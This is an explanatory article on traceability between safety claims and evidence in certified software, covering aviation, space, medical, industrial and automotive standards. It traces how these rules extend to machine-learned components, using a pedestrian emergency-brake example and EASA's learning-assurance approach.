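# Traceability between safety claims and evidence when an AI system's dependencies are only partly mapped

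## Safety claims, evidence and the links between them

In safety engineering, traceability is the ability to follow the connections between what a system must do, how engineers designed and built it, and the evidence that it works. Rules for aircraft, cars, railways and medical devices have long required it, but they were written mostly for ordinary software. Some of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written code.

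*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), the report of a seminar of researchers and practitioners, gives two reasons why regulators ask for traceability. Good records are an indirect sign that the developers worked in an orderly way. They also show, more directly, that someone explored the specific hazards, worked out how the system might fail and designed with that in mind.

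Records of this kind are also useful when a system changes. A test result describes the system as it was when engineers tested it. If somebody later changes a part that the result depended on, the result may no longer hold, and it is stale evidence until somebody checks. A dependency is anything whose change could make a claim false or a piece of evidence invalid, whether or not anyone has written it down. Engineers need to know the dependencies to decide which tests to repeat, but they usually know only some of them.

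### A brake that relies on a trained detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an automatic emergency brake for cars, built to run in a simulator, and publishes the full safety argument for its learned component along with the code. When radar picks up an object ahead, software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and both checks are passed.

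The team deliberately limited the operating domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work) to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the argument draws on 34 separate documents, data sets and other work products.

The top-level requirement is that the car shall brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The "only if" matters because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract unnecessary braking. The team derived the detector's requirements from this one, including 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres.

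Engineers then produce design items to meet the requirements. In ordinary software, these items are code modules. For a learned component, they also include the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A test checks an item against a requirement, and the test report is evidence for a claim, which is a statement about the system that its makers want others to accept.

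Some requirements, called derived requirements, have no parent in the original list because they arise during design and do not follow directly from a higher-level requirement. For example, if designers split a program into several units, they need requirements for how the units exchange data, although no customer asked for any.

### Links and the two directions of tracing

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. In *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016), a link has a source and a target, but people can follow it either way, and links joined end to end make a trace path. Many projects keep their links in a matrix. Borg and colleagues list the 12 requirements for their learned component as rows and the data requirements as columns, with a cross wherever a data requirement helps to meet that row's requirement.

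Forward tracing follows a requirement to what the team built to meet it and then to the tests of that work. If the path ends before it reaches a test, the team has either failed to build something or failed to check it. A complete set of forward paths shows that the team omitted no requirement on the list.

Backward tracing starts from a piece of code, a design element or a test and looks for the reason it exists. NASA's guidance on tracing, *SWE-052*, uses the word "orphan" for an element with no source. The project team has to discuss whether it needs the orphan, and if it does, somebody adds the missing requirement. Tracing can also start from a safety requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) notes that if the requirement has no clear hazard behind it, the hazard analysis may have missed one.

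Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, found the same two ideas in DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. Reviewers of the software requirements have to establish that everything in the system requirements appears there correctly, and that nothing appears there without a basis in the system requirements. Tracing alone cannot establish that the requirements appear correctly. A cross in a matrix records that somebody saw a connection between a requirement and a test, but a person still has to judge whether the test is any good.

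Tracing can also miss problems that arise before the specification is written. Gotel and Finkelstein's 1994 paper *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* distinguished tracing a specification forward into later work from tracing it back to its origins. In their studies of more than 100 practitioners, most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from before the specification was written. Aviation experience up to 2015 fits this finding. By Rushby's account, investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out.

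### A map with one link missing

A simplified brake has eight items. The camera software turns the sensor's signal into an image. The runtime software feeds that image to the trained network and acts on the output. The top claim is that the car brakes correctly for pedestrians within its operating domain. Each arrow means a change to the item on the left may affect the item on the right.

- braking requirement → detector requirement
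- braking requirement → camera software
- detector requirement → training data
- detector requirement → test report
- training data → weights
- camera software → runtime software
- weights → test report
- runtime software → test report
- test report → top claim

An auditor checking this map in both directions would find no orphans and no dead ends. Every path from the braking requirement reaches the test report and the top claim, and every other item leads back to the braking requirement.

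It still lacks a link from the camera software to the training data. The training images have to look like those from the car's camera. Borg and colleagues require the format of every sample to be representative of what the car's own sensors capture, and another of their data requirements covers where the sensors sit. Their training images have the same resolution as the car's camera, 752 by 480 pixels. They skipped the usual step of normalising the images because all of them came from the same simulator and had the same characteristics.

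Suppose the camera's supplier sends an update that brightens dark areas of the picture. The detector now receives images unlike those it was trained on. No arrow in the list leads from the update to the training data, so an engineer who relies on the list has no prompt to check whether the data still fit the new images. Working out which claims, designs and tests a change may affect is called impact analysis, and it is limited by the arrows in the list and the engineer's own knowledge.

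### Unrecorded links, wrong links and unknown dependencies

A trace gap is a link that exists, or that a rule requires, but that nobody has recorded. Often somebody knows about the link but did not write it down. In the published brake, for example, Borg and colleagues list 20 data requirements in their text, but their matrix has columns for only 19. The requirement without a column is for a data set with both positive and negative examples. The text explains why the team included it, so a reader can quickly restore the link. The project had put both its system requirements and its data specification through formal inspection, which suggests that such gaps arise easily.

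A wrong link is harder to spot, because the cell in the matrix is full. Imagine that the test report names the current weights, when the engineers in fact ran the test on the previous ones. Anyone who consults the record gets an answer and has no reason to look further. Rempel's classification of traceability problems has a category for wrong links, but the examples there are formal: a direct link stands where the project's plan calls for a path through an intermediate item, or the reverse. A program can check for that. It takes somebody who knows what happened on the day of the test to catch the wrong version of the weights. (Rempel also counts superfluous links, which no part of the plan calls for. They cost effort and clutter the record, but they do not hide a dependency.)

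Automatic checks do little to find dependencies that nobody knows of. Rempel's rules for missing links, for example, compare the links in the record with the types of link that the project decided in advance it needed. If nobody put "camera software to training data" on that list, the check reports the record as complete even if those links are missing.

According to Rushby, full assurance would require thinking of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. Those possibilities may be infinite, but the resources to explore them are limited. He gives the example of an argument that some element is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, which holds only if there are no other modes.

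An unrecorded link and an unknown dependency look the same in the documentation, because both are missing from it. The missing camera link could be either. The people who collected the images may know which release of the camera software they used, in which case someone can ask them and record the link. But if nobody has considered that image processing could affect the detector, asking will not help, and the dependency may be discovered only through a test or an accident.

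For ordinary code, engineers can often recover a lost link afterwards. Rempel lists matching names, the knowledge of experienced colleagues and the known structure of the project's documents among the sources they use. Some of this is possible for learned components too, since a team can record which data set produced which file of weights. But nobody can identify the weights that keep the miss rate under 7% the way a programmer can identify the lines of code that enforce a speed limit, and more careful record-keeping would not change that. The Ministry of Defence accepts that with machine learning it may be impossible to trace requirements explicitly through to the software implementation, and it tells contractors to supply alternative arguments in such cases.

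### Prescribed activities and safety cases

The consequences of a gap for the developer depend on the kind of regime. Prescriptive regulators list the activities and documents they expect, and the developer shows that each is in place. The length of the list depends on the assurance level, which is set by how bad a failure would be. DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. NASA likewise varies its tracing requirements by class of software. Projects in classes A to C must keep six kinds of link, including those from requirements to design and from design to code. Class D projects need only three, which connect the software requirements to hazards, verification and recorded non-conformances. Under rules like these, a missing link is a failure to comply, whether or not it makes the system less safe.

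Other regulators ask for a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The idea grew out of disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, the designers and operators in accidents such as Piper Alpha had failed to demonstrate that they had thought safety through systematically, although people were not ignorant of safety and standards existed. Safety cases made designers and operators responsible for demonstrating this.

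The new format did not guarantee that a safety case would explain its reasoning. Kelly had reviewed safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of analysis but barely explained how it supported the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. In such a document, every piece of evidence may be sound even though the links from evidence to claims are missing.

The two approaches overlap in practice. The Ministry of Defence leaves the choice of methods to the contractor, who must justify it in the safety case. But it requires records that trace each safety requirement to its source and back, and engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, which is evidence that could refute a safety claim. Writers on safety cases use the word "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A gap that the developers know about is a defeater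 because it gives them a reason to doubt the step from the test report to the top claim.

A prescriptive rule offers little help in judging how serious the doubt from a missing traceability link is. As Rushby points out, DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its methods, so a developer who cannot supply a link has no stated purpose by which to judge the loss. A safety case at least states its reasoning, so others can challenge it.

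The brake test report supports a claim about one set of weights, running with one release of the camera software, in the conditions of the test. The map omits the dependency that determines whether the report also supports a claim about the next release. If the team waits for a complete map, it will never claim anything, because according to Rushby nobody can finish one. If it treats every gap in the map as proof that two parts are independent, it will approve the camera update without rechecking the training data. Developers therefore need to decide what they may still claim when they know their map is incomplete.

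## What certification rules require when a link is missing

Certification rules for ordinary software settle part of that decision in advance by specifying which links a developer must record and what the developer must do when one is missing.

Aviation has some of the most detailed rules. Developers of software for commercial aircraft worked to DO-178B from 1992. Its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013, according to *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015).

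### Links and tests by assurance level

Under both versions, the software's assurance level determines which requirements the tests must cover and how much of the code those tests must reach.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements the tests must cover | Code the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | High-level and low-level | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and MC/DC |
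| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | High-level and low-level | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | High-level and low-level | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | High-level only | No set amount |

High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from directly. MC/DC means that tests show each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on code coverage, suggests a similar scale. Class A software should reach 100% on all three measures and class B software on the first two, while projects in classes C and D agree their own figures with a technical authority.

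At levels A to C, the aircraft developer must record a chain from the system requirements through the high-level and low-level software requirements to the source code. At level D, the chain stops at the high-level requirements. DO-178B had required level D developers to produce design data and source code but set almost no objectives for checking them. DO-178C dropped low-level requirements and source code from the evidence for level D. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that this makes it easier to use commercial software whose vendors do not hand over such material. Somebody still has to keep the source code, because other level D objectives require the developer to be able to regenerate the software.

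At level A, the chain extends past the source code to the instructions the compiler generates. Compilers sometimes generate instructions that do not correspond directly to anything the programmer wrote, and the developer has to look for these and verify them separately.

DO-178C also made the trace records themselves a required item. The links must work in both directions, but developers can choose the format. A link from a requirement to a test case helps show that the requirement has a test. Further links show that the team turned the whole test case into a procedure and ran it. A gap can therefore mean that nobody designed a test, that somebody designed one but turned only part of it into a procedure, or that nobody ran the procedure.

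### Why tests from requirements are not enough

A developer could complete every forward path in this chain and still deliver code that no requirement calls for. Tests written from the requirements may never run that code, so they would not reveal an unintended function in it. DO-178B therefore includes structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests ran. If the tests show that every intended function works, and the analysis shows that they reached all the code, there is less room for an unintended function. FAQ 43, an official clarification of DO-178B, gives this reasoning, and *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for NASA by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), reproduces it.

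The developer must write the tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. If some code remains unreached, any extra tests must also come from requirements. Choosing inputs by reading the code would raise the coverage figure without explaining why the code is there. FAQ 44, a companion clarification, adds that people who write tests from code also tend to treat whatever the code produces as the correct answer.

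Coverage analysis detects unexplained code only if the tests missed it. If a programmer adds an unrequested calculation to a function that runs on every cycle, the tests will run the calculation and the coverage tool will mark it as covered. Under FAQ 43, code counts as "exercised" only if somebody has also compared its behaviour with the requirements it traces to. A tool that counts executed lines cannot make that comparison, so people still have to trace the code back to its requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, explains that DO-178C uses the term "extraneous code" for any code that does not trace to a system or software requirement. The term applies whether or not the tests ran the code.

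### Four explanations for code the tests did not reach

A hypothetical function in an ordinary brake controller has two written requirements. At speeds up to 70 km/h, the car shall brake if there is a pedestrian ahead and the time to collision is under four seconds. Above 70 km/h, it shall not brake automatically.

```
 1  function brake_command(ttc, pedestrian, speed, radar_age):
 2      if radar_age > 200:              # milliseconds
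 3          return NO_BRAKE
 4      if speed > 70:                   # km/h
 5          return NO_BRAKE
 6      if TRAILER_VERSION:
 7          return gentle_brake(ttc, pedestrian)
 8      if pedestrian and ttc < 4:       # seconds
 9          return BRAKE
10      return NO_BRAKE
11      write_old_log(ttc)
```

The team runs two tests, both at 50 km/h with a fresh radar reading. In one, a pedestrian is three seconds away, and in the other the road is clear. Both tests pass, but lines 3, 5, 7 and 11 never run. Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible causes for unexecuted code from DO-178B: a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code and deactivated code. NASA uses the same four and requires the project manager to act on each.

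Line 5 has a requirement but no test. The team writes a test from the speed requirement, in which the car is travelling at 80 km/h with a pedestrian ahead, and checks that the car does not brake. The team does not change the code or the requirements.

Line 3 is useful, but no requirement covers the programmer's decision that the car should ignore radar readings more than 200 milliseconds old. The team has to write that decision down as a requirement, review it and then test it. Adding only a test would raise coverage without anyone reviewing the decision. It needs review because if the radar stalls, the car will stop braking for pedestrians without warning the driver.

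Line 11 can never run because it follows a return statement. It is probably left over from an earlier version, and the team deletes it.

Line 7 is deactivated code. It is for a version of the car that tows a trailer, and its setting is off in this version. Under DO-178C, the developer should plan for such code early, trace it to a requirement and include a mechanism that stops it from running by accident. The code should also be built as carefully as the rest, although code that will not run in any configuration may qualify for a lower level or lighter checks. NASA describes deactivated code as having no requirement in the current system. Line 7 fits both descriptions because it traces to a requirement, but only one for the trailer version.

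A coverage tool reports all four lines the same way, so people have to decide which explanation applies. They may be tempted to choose the one that takes the least work. For example, if the team labelled line 3 as deactivated, it could avoid asking what the car should do when the radar stalls. The FAA tells its engineers to check that developers have categorized such code correctly.

A coding mistake is also possible. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' examples, the programmer types B where the requirement has A. All four tests still produce the expected output, but the coverage analysis shows that they don't fully exercise the expression. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should find the error.

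### Whether dead code may stay

Under DO-178C, developers should remove all extraneous code, including dead code. They may keep it in the source only if they show that it is absent from the executable that runs on the aircraft and they have procedures to keep it out of future releases. Line 11 would qualify if the compiler left it out.

NASA's rules are more permissive about which code may fly. NASA's *9.06 Dead Code Exclusion* asks projects to eliminate unreachable code or reduce the risk from it. A project may keep the code if it analyzes what the code does, weighs removing it against keeping it, and explains why it does not endanger the mission. One reason is that missions often reuse software with functions they do not need. Each mission has to verify only its own requirements, so nobody may have checked the inherited functions for the new mission.

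For source code, however, NASA's advice is stricter. *8.19*, its page on safety-critical software, recommends removing dead code "if possible" and not relying on the compiler to do it, because the compiler would leave the code in the source that people have to maintain. DO-178C would allow line 11 to stay in the source with the right procedures, while NASA would advise deleting it. If the line ended up in the executable, NASA could accept it with a justification, but DO-178C would not allow it.

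NASA's guidance and DO-178C differ partly in vocabulary. NASA's examples of unreachable code include library functions that a mission never calls. DO-178C classifies such functions as deactivated code if they trace to a requirement.

### Derived requirements and the safety assessment

The new requirement for line 3 is a derived requirement, because neither of the two original requirements mentions old radar readings. Under DO-178C, the developer must record why it exists and send both the requirement and the reason to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety. The software team may not know what else the behaviour affects. In the brake example, the safety assessors might accept the 200-millisecond limit but add a warning light. The FAA tells its engineers to look for explicit feedback from the system side, so sending a list is not enough.

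DO-178B's definition of a derived requirement focused on whether the requirement had a parent, while DO-178C's focuses on its content. Under DO-178C, a requirement that adds behaviour beyond its parent is therefore derived even if it has a trace link. This matters because almost any requirement can be linked to a parent. If the team linked the 200-millisecond limit to the general braking requirement, the matrix would look complete, but the limit would still have to go to the safety assessors under DO-178C.

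NASA also wants a justification for requirements without a direct parent. It suggests tracing them either to the design decision that produced them or to a general requirement such as "system implementation". The general requirement supplies the missing link but explains very little, while the design decision records why the requirement exists.

All of this depends on someone noticing that a design choice has created a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that if nobody documents the requirement, there will probably be no test for it. Requirements coverage analysis will not reveal the omission because it covers only documented requirements, so structural coverage serves as the backup.

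### Components that arrive without full records

Developers often want to use software that somebody else wrote, but its records may be incomplete, secret or lost. The rules offer several ways to use such software without reconstructing the whole trace.

In medicine, the main standard is IEC 62304, which covers the development and maintenance of medical device software. *Medical Device Software Traceability*, by Mc Caffery, Casey and colleagues, sets out the standard's normal chain for hazards. The chain runs from the hazardous situation to the software item, then to the specific cause in the software, the measure that controls the risk and the check on that measure.

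The standard has separate provisions for software of unknown provenance, meaning generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. If the software's failure could contribute to an injury, the manufacturer must specify what the device needs the component to do and what hardware and software the component needs. The manufacturer must also identify the exact version and, if the supplier has published a list of known faults, check it for any that could lead to a hazard.

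The trace therefore stops at the edge of the component. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on off-the-shelf software, as Mc Caffery and colleagues describe it, similarly requires a manufacturer that adds or changes such a component to assess the effect on safety and trace each hazard to design requirements and test reports. Relying on a list of known faults has a weakness, because the list includes only faults that people have found and the supplier has chosen to publish.

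Aviation rules on previously developed software focus on what differs in the new use. If the processor changes, for instance, the developer identifies the affected parts and decides which tests to repeat. At least a few should always be repeated. The regulator can also consider a process's track record. Under FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a company may keep using its DO-178B processes for new software if those processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced software for a certified product at the same level or higher.

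If the records of older software do not meet the objectives, the developer can propose service history, which is evidence from the software's operation so far. DO-178C has these conditions:

- The developer knows which configuration was in service and what changed during the period.
- The past use and environment are relevant to the new ones.
- There is a sound method for counting operating time, in flight hours or, for software such as landing gear control, in the number of times it had to act.
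- The analysis takes account of any code that was inactive during the period.
- The developer has collected and analysed the problems that occurred.

The more credit the developer claims, the more history it needs, but DO-178C does not specify how much. The developer has to agree the details with the authority in advance. The FAA advises its engineers to involve technical specialists because the method is difficult. It also notes that DO-178C, unlike DO-178B, recognises an assurance case (the same kind of argument as a safety case) as a way to justify an alternative method.

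Industrial and automotive standards call a similar argument "proven in use". IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows it only for a component with a limited and clearly specified function. The evidence must show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. It must also come from a specific configuration of the component, used under conditions that are the same as or very similar to those of the intended use, and further analysis or testing must cover any differences.

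ISO 26262, the standard for cars, requires manufacturers at its highest assurance level, ASIL D, to show with 70% confidence that failures that could violate a safety goal occur less than once in a billion hours. Without any such failures, this takes 1.2 billion hours of operation. At the lowest level, ASIL A, it takes 12 million hours.

If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). For 70% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, that probability must be no more than 30%, so *rT* must be at least 1.2. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, *T* is therefore 1.2 billion hours. A million cars driving 400 hours a year would reach that total in three years, while a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need 400 years.

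### How strong service history is as evidence

Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, examined the method for the FAA and found it hard to use. They turned the existing guidance into a series of questions about how critical, new and complex the product is, how faults affect users, and whether the old and new environments match. Any negative answer is a reason to reconsider the data, and most paths through the questions lead the developer to discard the service history. A developer who can still use the data usually gets only partial credit, on terms negotiated with the authority case by case.

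A large part of the problem is that failure records often lack the detail needed to identify the cause of a failure or to compare two environments. Airlines typically send these records to manufacturers in monthly batches, and nobody collected them for certification.

Mutuel and colleagues also proposed a simpler method that combines hours in service with what the developer knows about the system as a whole. It would require more than a million equivalent flight hours for level A, 10,000 for level B, 100 for level C and one for level D. They say the method needs more research. By the calculation above, a million hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three per million hours. Regulators of large aircraft generally want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, so such a record could not support a level A claim by itself.

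Service history also leaves the problem of unknown dependencies largely unsolved. A developer who relies on it does not have to explain why the software works, but must show that the new conditions match the old ones in every relevant way. To do that, the developer must know which conditions are relevant. For example, a brake with a perfect record might fail after an update to a camera that nobody thought to include in the comparison.

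A complete trace is not a proven alternative to evidence with known weaknesses, because nobody has properly measured the benefits of a complete trace. Aviation software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work.

### Containing a gap, and the options under each regime

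Developers who can neither close a gap nor justify it may be able to limit the harm it could cause. DO-178C describes partitioning, which prevents one piece of software from interfering with another, and safety monitoring, which detects failures so that the system can respond. Developers then need evidence that the protection works. Even at level D, where they do not have to submit source code, they must document every detail that defines the partitioning mechanism. Critical software that takes data from a less critical component also needs protection against bad inputs.

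The last column of the table gives a situation where the argument fails. Depending on the regime, the developer may then lose credit for the evidence or be refused approval for the product.

| Regime | Close the gap | Justify it | Contain it by architecture | No credit or approval if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | Write the missing requirement or test; remove dead code | Give reasons for derived requirements; propose service history or another alternative method | Partitioning, safety monitoring, protection against running deactivated code | An objective remains unmet and the authority rejects the alternative |
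| NASA handbook (spaceflight) | Write the missing requirement or test; remove dead code if possible | Document the risk of uncovered or unreachable code and the reason for keeping it | Prevent such code from running by accident | The technical authority does not accept the proposed coverage, where it is negotiable |
| IEC 62304 and FDA guidance (medical devices) | Trace hazards to causes, controls and tests | Specify what the device needs from unknown-provenance software and check published faults | Separate critical software items from the rest | A submission lacks a required traceability analysis |
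| IEC 61508 (industrial systems) | Follow the standard development process | Show that the component is proven in use | Keep components independent of each other | The evidence comes from a different configuration or use, and nothing covers the difference |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Trace and test the safety requirements | Show that the component is proven in use | Show that components cannot interfere with each other | Hours in service fall short of the target for the level |

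## How standards for learned components fill the gap between requirements and weights

The rules for ordinary software assume that someone could, in principle, trace the requirements all the way to the code. For a learned component, engineers can record the requirements and the weights, but the links between them do not exist.

### Where the chain breaks

In Borg and colleagues' pedestrian braking system, the detector's requirements, such as a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres, come from the braking requirement. Engineers can record and review that step like any other. At the other end of the chain from requirements to weights, a team can show that the program in the car computes what the file of trained weights specifies.

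DO-178C would call for low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, between the detector's higher-level requirements and its weights, but nobody can write them. They would have to define the difference between a pedestrian and a signpost in pixel values, and a team that could do that would program the rule directly. Instead, the team supplies labelled images, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on those images.

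As a result, no weight implements an identifiable requirement. If someone deleted the speed check from the hypothetical brake controller, the car would still brake for pedestrians. In a network, most weights affect the output for most images, so changing one may shift many detections slightly or have no visible effect. Retraining from a different random start usually produces different weights, which may meet the 7% limit equally well.

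SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a presentation to the FAA by the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning. One gap the committee lists in current certification is that the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

The break also disables a safeguard against unintended functions. In ordinary code, a line that the tests never reach prompts someone to ask why it is there. The program that runs a network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single image can execute nearly all of it, and a coverage tool would report success after one test. (Researchers have proposed other coverage criteria for networks and tested them in experiments.)

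Whether the break counts as a failure to comply depends on the assurance level. DO-178C calls for low-level requirements only at levels A to C, so a learned component at level D would have every link the standard requires.

### From weights to running code

The last link, from the trained network to the version that runs on the target computer, can be exact. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to demonstrate this for aircraft. Developers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and then convert it for the aircraft's computer. The conversion may store numbers with less precision or change the order of additions, and because computers round after each operation, even a different order can change the result.

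Valot and colleagues place a neutral description between the trained and converted versions that defines every operation without reference to the training software. They reserve part of the permitted error for the conversion. Suppose a network estimates distances, and the requirement allows an average error of 50 cm. If the trained version has an average error of 45 cm on the test data, and the converted version's outputs never differ from the trained version's by more than 5 cm, the converted version also meets the requirement on those data.

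The description can have four levels of detail. The simplest gives only the mathematical functions. The second adds the number formats, and the third adds the order of every operation. The fourth also specifies how the hardware carries out each operation and rounds the result, so that the outputs match bit for bit. A more detailed description takes more work but leaves a smaller error to allow for. In several industrial cases, Valot and colleagues found that the converted models could keep the required properties, even at reduced precision.

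This method shows only that the copy in the car behaves like the network in the laboratory, including any failures to detect pedestrians. The comparison also covers only the images in the data set, unless the developer has matched every operation.

Some hardware hides part of the link. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. It points out that on Nvidia's graphics processors, proprietary software translates the documented instructions into those that the chip executes. A manufacturer could close that gap by disclosing the translation, but no disclosure would supply the missing low-level requirements.

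### Why the missing link becomes statistical

A network that has stopped learning is deterministic: the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains how it can still have a probability of failure. Nobody knows which images it will meet, so the probability is a sum over the possible inputs:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

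A camera update can raise the network's failure probability without changing its weights. The weights determine which inputs the network gets wrong, but how often each input occurs depends on the camera and the surroundings.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A missed warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are the main safeguard. An earlier safety analysis had allowed the sign detector to cause a missed warning in at most 4 of every 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because an average flight passes two such signs.

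Some of the next steps are arithmetic. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. The aircraft therefore travels about 66 metres before it stops. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. The design uses 12 images to confirm the sign.

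The permissible miss rate for a single image depends on whether misses in different images are independent, which a drawing of the system would not show. Suppose the system warns the pilot if it detects the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images. If misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet a limit of 2 missed warnings per 10,000 signs. But the images show the same sign in the same light within about a second, so misses are unlikely to be independent. If the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, the limit for single images is also 2 in 10,000, which is 600 times stricter. The real figure lies between these two, and the team has to measure how strongly the misses cluster to find it. To show with 95% confidence that the complete system meets the limit, the team would need about 15,000 independent encounters without a missed warning.

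A developer also has to show that performance on known data will carry over to new data. EASA asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on the gap between the two error rates that holds with a stated probability. One classical formula bounds the gap by

√[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

where *N* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and *d* measures how many different patterns this type of model can fit. Large networks have a large *d*. If *d* is one million, a million training images give a bound of 83 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take more than 120 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

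A separate test set gives a much better bound because the bound doesn't depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test images are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Both bounds assume that future images come from the same source as the test images, so neither would hold after a camera update that changes how the images look.

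### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's substitute for the missing links is called learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left arm and tests covering ever larger parts of the system up the right. EASA and Daedalean's first report on neural networks, from 2020, adapted this into a W, which Cima and colleagues developed further. The steps are as follows:

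1. Engineers set the requirements for the learned component.
2. They collect, label and prepare data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of model, the training method and the performance measures.
4. They train the model and use the validation set to compare versions.
5. They evaluate the chosen model on the test set.
6. They convert the model for the aircraft's hardware.
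7. They check that the converted model still performs as required.
8. They check independently that they used the data correctly and that the data matched the requirements.
9. They verify the requirements in the complete system.

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA set objectives for these steps. Developers have to define the learned component's operating domain through measurable parameters and trace these, where applicable, to the operating domain of the whole system. Some parameters come from the sensors, such as a camera's brightness and contrast. The paper also lists the use of different cameras in design and in operation as a source of data errors. Either entry could have prompted an engineer to add the link from camera software to training data that was missing from the simplified brake map. A checklist like this helps with dependencies that somebody else has already discovered.

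Under EASA's objectives for data, tracing is as exact as it is in ordinary software. The agency expects developers to trace each data set to its source through every intermediate version and to show that they can reproduce each operation on it. Developers also have to keep the data sets and the tools that transformed them under version control.

Showing that the data are complete is much harder. One method divides each parameter of the operating domain into ranges and counts the examples in every combination. With ten parameters and five ranges each, there are almost 9.8 million combinations. EASA expects the performance evaluation to cover every pair of parameters, which here means only 1,125 combinations. Covering only pairs could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined, such as low sun, a wet surface and a dirty lens. EASA also accepts that nobody can list every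 possible image background, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

Training involves many choices that no higher-level requirement dictates, such as how heavily to penalise a missed object compared with a false alarm. EASA treats the requirements that result from these choices much as DO-178C treats derived requirements. Influential choices therefore receive a safety review, but the review does not show which weights they affected.

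Under another objective, a developer who buys a trained model should analyse the functions that the aircraft does not need and prepare to deactivate them. This is awkward to carry over from ordinary code, where the developer can identify and block the unused module. If the model detects 80 kinds of object and the aircraft needs only one, the developer can suppress the other 79 outputs, but much of the network that produces them also produces the one the aircraft needs.

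Evidence can also lose its validity during development. A team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test is effectively training the model on that test. EASA warns that if a team returns to the data or the settings after poor test results, the test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new one.

### Draft aviation standards and a specification for cars

The standard from the SAE and EUROCAE committee, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still unfinished. The committee began work in 2019, and the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 the working group's EUROCAE web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

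The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will not apply above level C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The draft treats the models and the data processing they need as a single unit, so the existing standards continue to apply to everything outside it. For the unit itself, the committee relies on performance. It holds that safety in machine learning amounts to meeting thresholds and accepting a stated amount of error.

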